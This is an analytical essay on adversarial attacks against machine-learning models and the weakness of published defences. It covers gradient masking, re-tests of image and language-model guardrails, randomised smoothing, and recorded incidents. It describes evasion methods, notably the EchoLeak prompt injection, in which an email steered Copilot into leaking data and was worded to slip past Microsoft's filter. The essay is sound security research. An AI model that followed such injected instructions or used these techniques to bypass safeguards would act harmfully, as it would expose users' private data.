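The linear model with 10,000 inputs described earlier gives a picture of a panda a score of 3.5, and an attack that follows the gradient lowers the score to −3.5. Suppose the developer adds a last step that rounds the score to the nearest thousandth. Ordinary pictures get the same labels as before. But a very small change to a pixel now usually leaves the rounded score unchanged, so the slope for every input is zero. The attack has no direction to follow and doesn't change the picture, so the developer records perfect robustness.

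Rounding the score leaves the model as vulnerable as it was. An attacker who calculates the slopes from the unrounded score gets the same altered picture, and its rounded score is still −3.5. An attacker who can't see inside the model can change the pixels by larger amounts and measure how the rounded score responds.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a published defence with much the same flaw. Its last step took the exponential of a number and then the logarithm of the result. In theory this returns the original number, but on a computer it made the gradients unreliable. With that step removed, attacks got past the defence.

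Other defences hide gradients by compressing the picture, resizing it at random or passing it through a second network trained to clean it. Athalye and colleagues found ways around each of these. If a step returns something close to its input, as compression does, the attacker runs it normally but leaves it out when calculating the gradient. If a step is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

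Developers can also check for signs of hidden gradients. A one-step attack may do better than one with many steps, or a black-box attack better than a white-box one. Neither should happen in a sound test, because the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one. Another sign is that the attack fails on some pictures even when there is no limit on how much the attacker may change them.

### Three rounds of re-testing

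Athalye's team and Tramèr's team each re-tested a group of published defences for classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) did the same for language models.

| Re-test | Defences examined | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 6 failed completely and 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | All were weaker than claimed, and most gave no protection |
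| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | All failed fully or substantially, most with attack success rates above 90% |

The 2018 sample is the best guide to how often defences failed, because it covered every defence accepted at ICLR, a leading conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defences hid gradients, and attacks broke all seven. One of them resized each picture at random and added a border. Its inventors had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called a broader attack "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged the gradient over the random changes reduced the accuracy to zero.

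Another of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. In the re-test, accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 47% for Mądry's adversarial training without the encoding. Adding the encoding made the network less robust because the attack used in training was too weak to prepare it for stronger ones. The two defences that survived were Mądry's method and a variant of it.

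By 2020 nearly all inventors of defences were testing them against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017, according to Tramèr and colleagues. Tramèr's team attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, choosing each to illustrate a different idea, so the sample wasn't random. But they reported every defence they had selected, and the inventors of twelve agreed that the attacks worked. The inventors of the other did not reply.

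One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to the picture make the loss jump. When combined with adversarial training, its reported accuracy under attack was 50.0%. Tramèr's team smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the picture, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

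Another defence tries to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to a picture and measuring how the model's raw scores change. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks are easy to detect because they leave the picture either very close to the decision boundary or classified with unusually high confidence. Tramèr's team altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, adjusted the attack for the noise, and got every altered picture past the detector.

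Carlini helped write all three re-tests, and had evaded ten other detectors with Wagner in 2017, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020), he writes that he had expected clear progress since 2018 but found defences failing in the same way as before. Some researchers argued at length that their defences didn't hide gradients when they did. He blames the difficulty of good testing and a shortage of expert reviewers for the 50 to 100 defences submitted to each major machine learning conference. Inventors also have little reason to break their own work, since doing so makes it very hard to publish.

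The 2025 re-test found the same problem in language models. The twelve defences covered four approaches: changing the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering inputs or outputs, and running checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Many developers had tested their defences by simply reusing a fixed set of old prompts, which Nasr and colleagues consider worse than how image defences were tested a decade earlier.

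Nasr's team used four kinds of attacker. Three were programs that generate an attack, score the result and revise the attack to improve the score. One used gradients, one reinforcement learning and one an evolutionary search. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded every time.

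This makes language models harder to test than image classifiers. PGD gives developers of image classifiers a decent first test because it runs automatically, takes little compute and finds adversarial images far better than a person could. No program yet does the same for prompts, and few developers can recruit 500 people to attack a model by hand. The high success rates came from long searches, as Shade's did. Filters still stop unsophisticated attackers, so Nasr and colleagues recommend them as one part of a defence.

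### Whether researchers write too many attack papers

Researchers may also be producing too few defences because of the field's incentives, as Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*.

Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 systematic reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to one. The gap was wider in security conferences and journals, which had 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, than in general AI ones, which had 332 and 297. It opened around 2016 and persisted as the field grew, so Zhang doubts that it exists only because the field is young and still identifying its problems.

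Zhang then attributes the gap to what it takes to publish. An attack paper needs to show only one failure, perhaps of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence paper has to show that a method works against many attackers and on many models without making the product slow or inaccurate. Each new product also gives attackers a new target to write a paper about. Researchers continue to credit the discovery of a weakness, but they treat a defence as provisional until somebody breaks it. Some defences also need new hardware or changes to a commercial service, which a university can't easily make. Zhang concludes that the field should reward defensive work more, but doesn't say how.

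One reply is that researchers have to learn how systems fail before they can protect them. Zhang accepts this for new subjects but not for older ones such as adversarial examples and membership inference, where researchers have spent years describing the threats. That distinction seems right, and it would mean that more attack research is still useful for newer subjects such as agents.

Another reply is that paper counts miss the defences companies use, because companies rarely publish them. One of the 16 reviews reported no known industry defences against several kinds of model extraction, which could mean that none exist or that companies keep them secret. Zhang answers that secret defences don't help anyone else learn what works. This is true, but the count still can't show how well protected commercial systems are.

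The sample is a more serious problem. Zhang acknowledges that it reflects the reviews' choice of citations, and the ratio depends heavily on which reviews are included. Counting a paper once for each review that cites it gives 787 attacks and 563 defences, or 1.4 to one. The ratio would fall to 1.1 without one review of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, and rise to 1.9 without one review of certified robustness, which cites 19 attacks and 162 defences.

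The re-tests also suggest that more defence papers alone would not help much. In Zhang's data, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the conferences that accepted the thirteen defences Tramèr's team defeated, have more defence papers than attack papers. Zhang says that defences face a stricter standard than attacks, while Carlini complains that reviewers keep accepting broken ones. Both could be right if, as Carlini thinks, reviewers push inventors to claim too much by demanding strong results against every kind of attacker, and then lack the expertise to check the claims. Better testing would help more than a larger number of papers, although Zhang's rules would probably count a re-test as an attack paper.

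### A guarantee with a small radius

A mathematical proof can end the cycle of new defences and new attacks, at least for a limited set of changes. A classifier has certified robustness on a picture if somebody has proved that no change within a certain distance can alter the picture's label. Differential privacy gives a comparable guarantee about training data, and one of the early proofs for image classifiers used its mathematics.

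The method that first worked on large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed exactly. The classifier makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the underlying network gives most often. The noise in each input number follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than half, no change with an L2 length below

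R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve at which a share p of the curve lies below. With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the copies labelled "panda", it is about 1.28, so R is 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst possible network. An attacker who shifts the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Of all the networks that label 90% of the original cloud "panda", the one that loses the most "panda" labels has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with the remaining 10% of the cloud on the far side. A shift of 0.64 moves the middle of the cloud onto that boundary, so the "panda" share falls to exactly half. After any smaller shift, "panda" keeps its majority. The proof needs no assumptions about the network's design, and Cohen and colleagues showed that nobody can prove a larger radius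 from these percentages alone.

The radius is small in practice. Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct label for 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. A change of length 1.0 can turn one pixel value from black to white or alter 1,000 values by 8 levels each out of 255. The panda attack changed each of the 150,528 numbers in GoogLeNet's input by roughly one level, which gives a length of about 1.5. Smoothing could therefore certify between 19% and 37% of pictures against a change of that size.

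More noise increases the radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. The classifier that did best at a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the one that did best at 3.0 labelled only 44% correctly. The underlying network also has to train on noisy pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares three older methods that limit the total of all the changes to a picture. At the smallest radius, these methods certified 56% to 70% of CIFAR-10 pictures when the network had trained on noisy pictures, and 10% to 13% when it had not, which is hardly better than guessing.

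Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the classifier estimates it from a sample and uses a cautiously low figure. The guarantee therefore holds with very high probability, not certainty. Cohen's team used up to 100,000 noisy copies per picture. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures this way takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes each. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result. The Laplace-bridged method replaces much of the sampling with a formula, making certification almost ten times as fast. Both still require choosing a distance in advance.

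A certificate also shows only that the model would give the same answer for similar inputs, so a wrong answer can be certified. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack", which exploits this with changes that are larger than the certified radius but still look natural. Stickers on a stop sign also fall outside the radius, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two prompts as there is for two pictures.

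### What the 2026 impossibility proof shows

In June 2026 NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and monitoring that control what an AI system will accept or do. The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, who led the writing of NIST's taxonomy of attacks. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement.

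The main theorem concerns an ideal system with unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. It assumes a fixed policy that forbids some prompts, and a checker that accepts only true statements that come with a proof it can verify. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.

Vassilev then considers statements of the form "no program of n bits or fewer can output this prompt". Only finitely many programs are that short, so the statement must be true of some forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then try every forbidden prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepted a pair, and output that prompt. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n itself, and writing down a million takes just 20 bits. For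 a large enough n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that was proved to be beyond any program that short. This contradiction means the checker can never verify such a statement.

The theorem thus shows that no checker can confirm certain true statements about forbidden prompts. But these statements are about the length of programs, and a filter doesn't need to know the shortest program for a prompt to block it. The proof by itself doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will get past any policy. Nobody can jailbreak a system that refuses every prompt, for example, though such a system is useless. Any argument that guardrails must fail therefore has to assume that they let a wide range of useful prompts through, and show that some harmful ones will inevitably get through too.

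A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle somebody could mark each one as allowed or forbidden. Vassilev points out that there are not enough resources on Earth to test them all. That practical objection is convincing, but it concerns the size of the task, not incompleteness. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, found that some impossibility theorems in the field rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use, and the same caution seems appropriate for this theorem. The three re-tests are better evidence that current guardrails will fail.

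*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, from April 2026, proves that any fixed verifier that never makes a false claim will fail to certify some behaviour that complies with a policy, once the behaviour is complex enough. A system could still prove that a particular action is safe. If an operator blocked every action without such a proof, the limit would make the system less useful but not less safe.

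Vassilev proved that these prompts exist, but the proof gives attackers no method for finding them. A policy update can also stop attacks that worked against the old version. NIST therefore recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails to cover them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. The three re-tests can't show how close any defence is to that point, because they measured whether an attacker could succeed, not the resources needed. Nasr's team deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power.

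## Attacks recorded outside the laboratory

Public records of attacks on deployed models are far fewer than the thousands of research papers, and they mix real attacks with exercises. The re-tests of defences don't show how often criminals, spies or bored users attack these models.

### What the records admit

MITRE is a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. Its ATLAS catalogue lists techniques for attacking AI systems and illustrates them with case studies. The catalogue draws on both real attacks and realistic demonstrations by "red teams", people who attack a system to test it (MITRE, 2023), so the number of case studies is not a count of real attacks.

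MITRE launched ATLAS in June 2021 with 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). An October release added two, both based on work by researchers (MITRE, 2021). Later totals come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the security company Trend Micro and EC-Council, which trains security staff. EC-Council doesn't date its figure, but it also mentions 170 techniques, about the number CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* gives for the May 2026 release, so the figure may date from around then.

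| Date | Case studies | Count given by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2021 | 13 | MITRE |
| October 2021 | 15 | MITRE |
| 2025, before September | 31 | Trend Micro |
| September 2025 | 33 | MITRE |
| About May 2026 | 57 | EC-Council |

ATLAS gained 18 case studies in the four years to September 2025 and another 24 in roughly the next eight months. A MITRE project to expand the catalogue, rather than a sudden rise in attacks, could account for most of the increase. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the project, which involved 16 companies, produced more than 20 new case studies, made it easier to submit others and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

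MITRE's first cases were not a representative sample. According to its *Case Studies Page*, the organisation chose them to cover a range of attacks and attackers, from average users to researchers and a fully equipped red team. That list does not include criminals. One case was an ordinary security lapse at Clearview AI, a face-recognition company whose misconfigured code repository let an outside researcher register as a user.

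Since September 2025, MITRE has labelled each technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A "realized" technique doesn't necessarily make a model err. For example, MITRE (2026) gives that label in its July release to "Acquire Public AI Artifacts", which covers downloading published models and datasets that can help an attacker prepare.

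The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, has a much wider scope and accepts any harm or near miss involving an AI system. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. Many of these are accidents, or scams in which the attacker used AI as a tool, for example to fake a voice on the telephone. The database relies heavily on news reports, so its total also rises with press interest.

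Vulnerability databases record flaws in products, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The main database, the CVE list, is difficult to search for attacks on machine learning. Its entry for EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, contains the phrase "AI command injection", so a search for "prompt injection" could miss it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a shorter list of flaws that attackers have exploited. In May 2025 it added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, but this was a missing login check, which would be just as dangerous in software without a model.

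### Flaws that researchers found

In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber announced that it had found a way to evade Cylance's antivirus product, which used machine learning to score programs. Its researchers reverse-engineered the product and found that it was strongly biased towards rating files from a popular computer game as safe. When they added text from the game to malicious programs, the product passed most of them, and the programs still worked. Lowd and Meek had used a similar method against spam filters in 2005, adding words from legitimate mail to spam.

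In the same year, Will Pearce and Nick Landers attacked Proofpoint's email filter. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of messages it processed, so they could send messages, read the scores and train a substitute model. They then used the substitute to find words that would improve a message's score. The flaw is listed in the CVE list, which is unusual for model extraction.

EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is the best-documented case of prompt injection against a widely used product. An attacker could send an employee an email with instructions for Microsoft's Copilot to put private data into the address of an image. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it might retrieve the email along with private files. If Copilot followed the instructions, the employee's software would send the data to the attacker when it tried to load the image, without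 the employee clicking on anything. The researchers got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human reader. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

All three attacks worked on commercial products, so they are much better evidence of danger than a test on CIFAR-10. They don't show that criminals were using the same methods.

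### Attacks that did harm

The 2016 attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay is still the clearest example of a training-stage attack outside research. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* attributes it to ordinary Twitter users who coordinated their messages. However, some of the worst tweets came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed, not from what Tay had learned.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, calls the Tay episode "non-adversarial from a ML perspective" because ordinary people carried it out without an algorithm. That definition seems too narrow, since the users deliberately corrupted what the model learned. But a wider definition that includes Tay doesn't add many cases. The paper notes that a 2022 survey of poisoning attacks marked none as having occurred in real life.

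The most expensive recorded case at the inference stage is a fraud against face recognition. In its fact sheet, MITRE puts the losses at more than $77 million and describes the victim, which was in China, only as a foreign tax authority. From 2018, two people turned purchased photographs of strangers into moving images of faces and fed these to the tax system's identity check in place of live video from a phone's camera. They then issued false invoices through a shell company. In 2021, the South China Morning Post reported a similar sum as the face value of the invoices, so the fraudsters may have kept much less.

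The attackers didn't need to compute a perturbation or know anything about the model's parameters. The system probably recognised the faces correctly and failed only to detect that no living person was in front of the camera. This is still evasion, but it has little in common with the panda example, in which a computed perturbation made the model misclassify the image.

If Anthropic's account is right, the distillation campaigns against Claude are the largest recorded attacks at the deployment stage. The harm from the compromised Python packages is more certain, but those attacks would have worked without a trained model.

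### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance published its investigation on 3 November, which Muncaster (2026) follows step by step in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallets. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download an "assignment" that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and used the tool to get into two colleagues' computers. One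 of these computers held a token for deploying software. Nine days later, the attackers used the token to run a malicious script and received money from Binance's wallets within minutes.

The June infection helped the hackers choose their targets, but Binance had dealt with the infected computer, and they got back in through the fake interview. Landymore (2026) blames programming with AI because the first engineer had been trying to install an AI coding tool, but the headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, overstates that connection.

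Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, lists the poisoned software, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission, and concludes that "None of it required a model". In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that the new element was the attackers' use of the victim's own AI. Segal's company sells a system for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, so he benefits commercially from concern about fake interviews, but his list closely matches Binance's account. Binance, having lost billions, also has an interest in describing its attackers as sophisticated rather than its own controls as weak.

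Muncaster's summary doesn't explain how the hackers used the AI tool, so it is unclear whether this was an adversarial attack. If they gave it commands as the engineer whose computer they controlled, the tool worked as designed, and any remote administration program with the same permissions would have served them as well. If they planted text that made the model act against its instructions, the attack was prompt injection. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which would be sensible in either case. Until more details come out, the theft is better evidence about the permissions companies give their AI tools than about attacks on models.

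### The sceptical case

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers usually get past machine learning systems with simple tricks and guesswork, and rarely need the methods that fill the research literature. The team included people from Meta and the security company Norton. They start from the premise that an attacker wants a result at the lowest cost, and that computing an adversarial example is only one of the costs. They cite Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature. Berlin also asked why his company should prioritize adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past its detectors.

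The model is also only one part of a product. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, and most attacks can be stopped in the upper ones, which don't necessarily use machine learning. A spammer whose post disappears may not know which layer caught it, or may find out only much later. That makes it very hard to make the repeated queries that many black-box attacks need.

Apruzzese and colleagues also read all 88 papers on attacks or defences that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% dealt with images, and 80% used standard benchmark data. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022, but nothing in the public records suggests that this happened.

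Direct evidence comes from a set of 100 real phishing pages that had evaded a security company's detector. Phishing pages imitate a login page to steal passwords. Two researchers examined each page and tried to work out why the detector had missed it. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reproduces their counts. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). The company's name was missing from 16 pages and the logo from 13. The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, an average of about one and a half per page.

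*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found similar tricks in a much larger collection of real pages. One phisher wrote "facebook" in capitals and a different font. Removing a logo defeats a detector that identifies a page by its logo.

The sceptical argument is still made about network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. Outsiders can't see the detector's parameters or easily query it, and they can't freely change many features of network traffic because those features depend on one another.

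Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't pay for robust models. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks that always succeed, and a robust model is less accurate by z. If every error costs the same, the two models break even when

z = A · p.

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a company should accept an accuracy loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. In Bunzel's comparison, adversarially trained models for small photographs lost an average of 7.6 points. About 8% of inputs would have to be attacks to justify that loss, even before counting the extra cost of training.

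The result depends heavily on the assumed costs, as Raff and colleagues recognise. A borrower who receives a loan by mistake may repay it, while a fraudster will move the money abroad. If each successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same starting equation allows a loss of 8.7 points, and the robust model becomes worthwhile at an attack rate of 1%. A company therefore needs to know its own attack rate and costs before using the general recommendation.

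*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a program that ranks the possible attacks on an individual system by risk. The system's owner answers questions about how easily a particular attacker could reach the model and how much damage different failures would do. This ranking is more useful than a laboratory success rate. But the program takes its estimates of attack success from the research literature, so it can't correct for the difference between experiments and real use.

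### Secrecy, missed attacks and agents

Secrecy is one reply to the sceptics, but it can explain the shortage of recorded attacks on models only if companies hide these attacks more successfully than others. Victims do seem reluctant to speak publicly, since there would otherwise be no point in MITRE accepting anonymised reports. However, ransomware and stolen passwords also embarrass companies, and plenty of those cases become public.

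Attacks on models may go unrecorded because many are hard to recognise. A phishing page that gets through looks like an ordinary error by the detector. In the study of 100 phishing pages, the two researchers could identify a blurred logo by eye, but not a change too small to see, and they couldn't know whether the phisher had blurred the logo on purpose or just copied it badly. Privacy attacks are even harder to notice, because membership inference may look like normal queries and takes nothing that the owner would miss. The lack of recorded crashes caused by altered stop signs is fairly good evidence that such attacks are rare, because somebody would investigate a crash, but the lack of recorded membership inference is very weak evidence that it is rare.

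Attackers can also automate the search for changes that evade a detector without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines Gmail's malware filter, which uses a model called Magika to identify each file's type. Google has published Magika, so anyone can compute its gradients. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and Google has since deployed a stronger version. The paper acknowledges that real attackers might not compute gradients, and suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best ones. Such attacks would be consistent with the title claim of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

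Agents may make the dispute over gradients less important. Prompt injection takes little effort, and attackers can gain more by using it against an agent than against a chatbot, so the sceptics' argument implies that criminals will use it. The malicious chat templates on Hugging Face are an early sign, but malspark found only five, and researchers rather than criminals revealed EchoLeak.

### Surveys of practitioners

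Surveys of the people who build and protect models avoid some of the problems with public records. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, Franziska Boenisch, Kathrin Grosse and Jaron Mink led four of the earlier ones. The latest is *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026).

| Survey | Sample | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | 28 companies | Most did not know how to respond to an attack, and only 6 were ready to assign staff to robust models |
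| Boenisch and colleagues, 2021 | 72 practitioners | Few were aware of the threats, and they put functionality before security |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 practitioners | Many saw little reason for countermeasures |
| Mink and colleagues, 2023 | 21 practitioners | Lack of exposure to the subject and its tools kept awareness low |
| Kakkad and colleagues, 2026 | 12 professionals, plus university students | Professionals with a background in security were more concerned |

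These surveys mostly measure how worried respondents are, which may have little to do with the number of attacks. For example, someone who has never heard of model extraction won't notice it in the query logs.

The 2026 survey adds little evidence about how attitudes have changed. Kakkad and colleagues recruited some of their 12 professionals at a conference in 2023, and the sample is too small to represent an industry. They ran six tests for links between the participants' backgrounds and their concern about attacks. Education in security was linked to concern (p = 0.017), but education in machine learning was not (p = 0.101). Only the link with work experience in privacy (p = 0.001) meets the usual correction for six tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. The paper's text appears to misattribute this link to education in privacy.

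Professionals and students also answered different questions in the survey. The students, at Carnegie Mellon University, rated two security exercises they had tried, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot's training data. Their answers show that the exercises interested them, but don't establish that universities worry more about attacks than companies do.

A survey of 271 industrial practitioners, published in 2024, compared the threat models behind the six most studied attacks with how companies used AI. Each attack applied to some real systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information about the model or its data that real attackers could seldom get.
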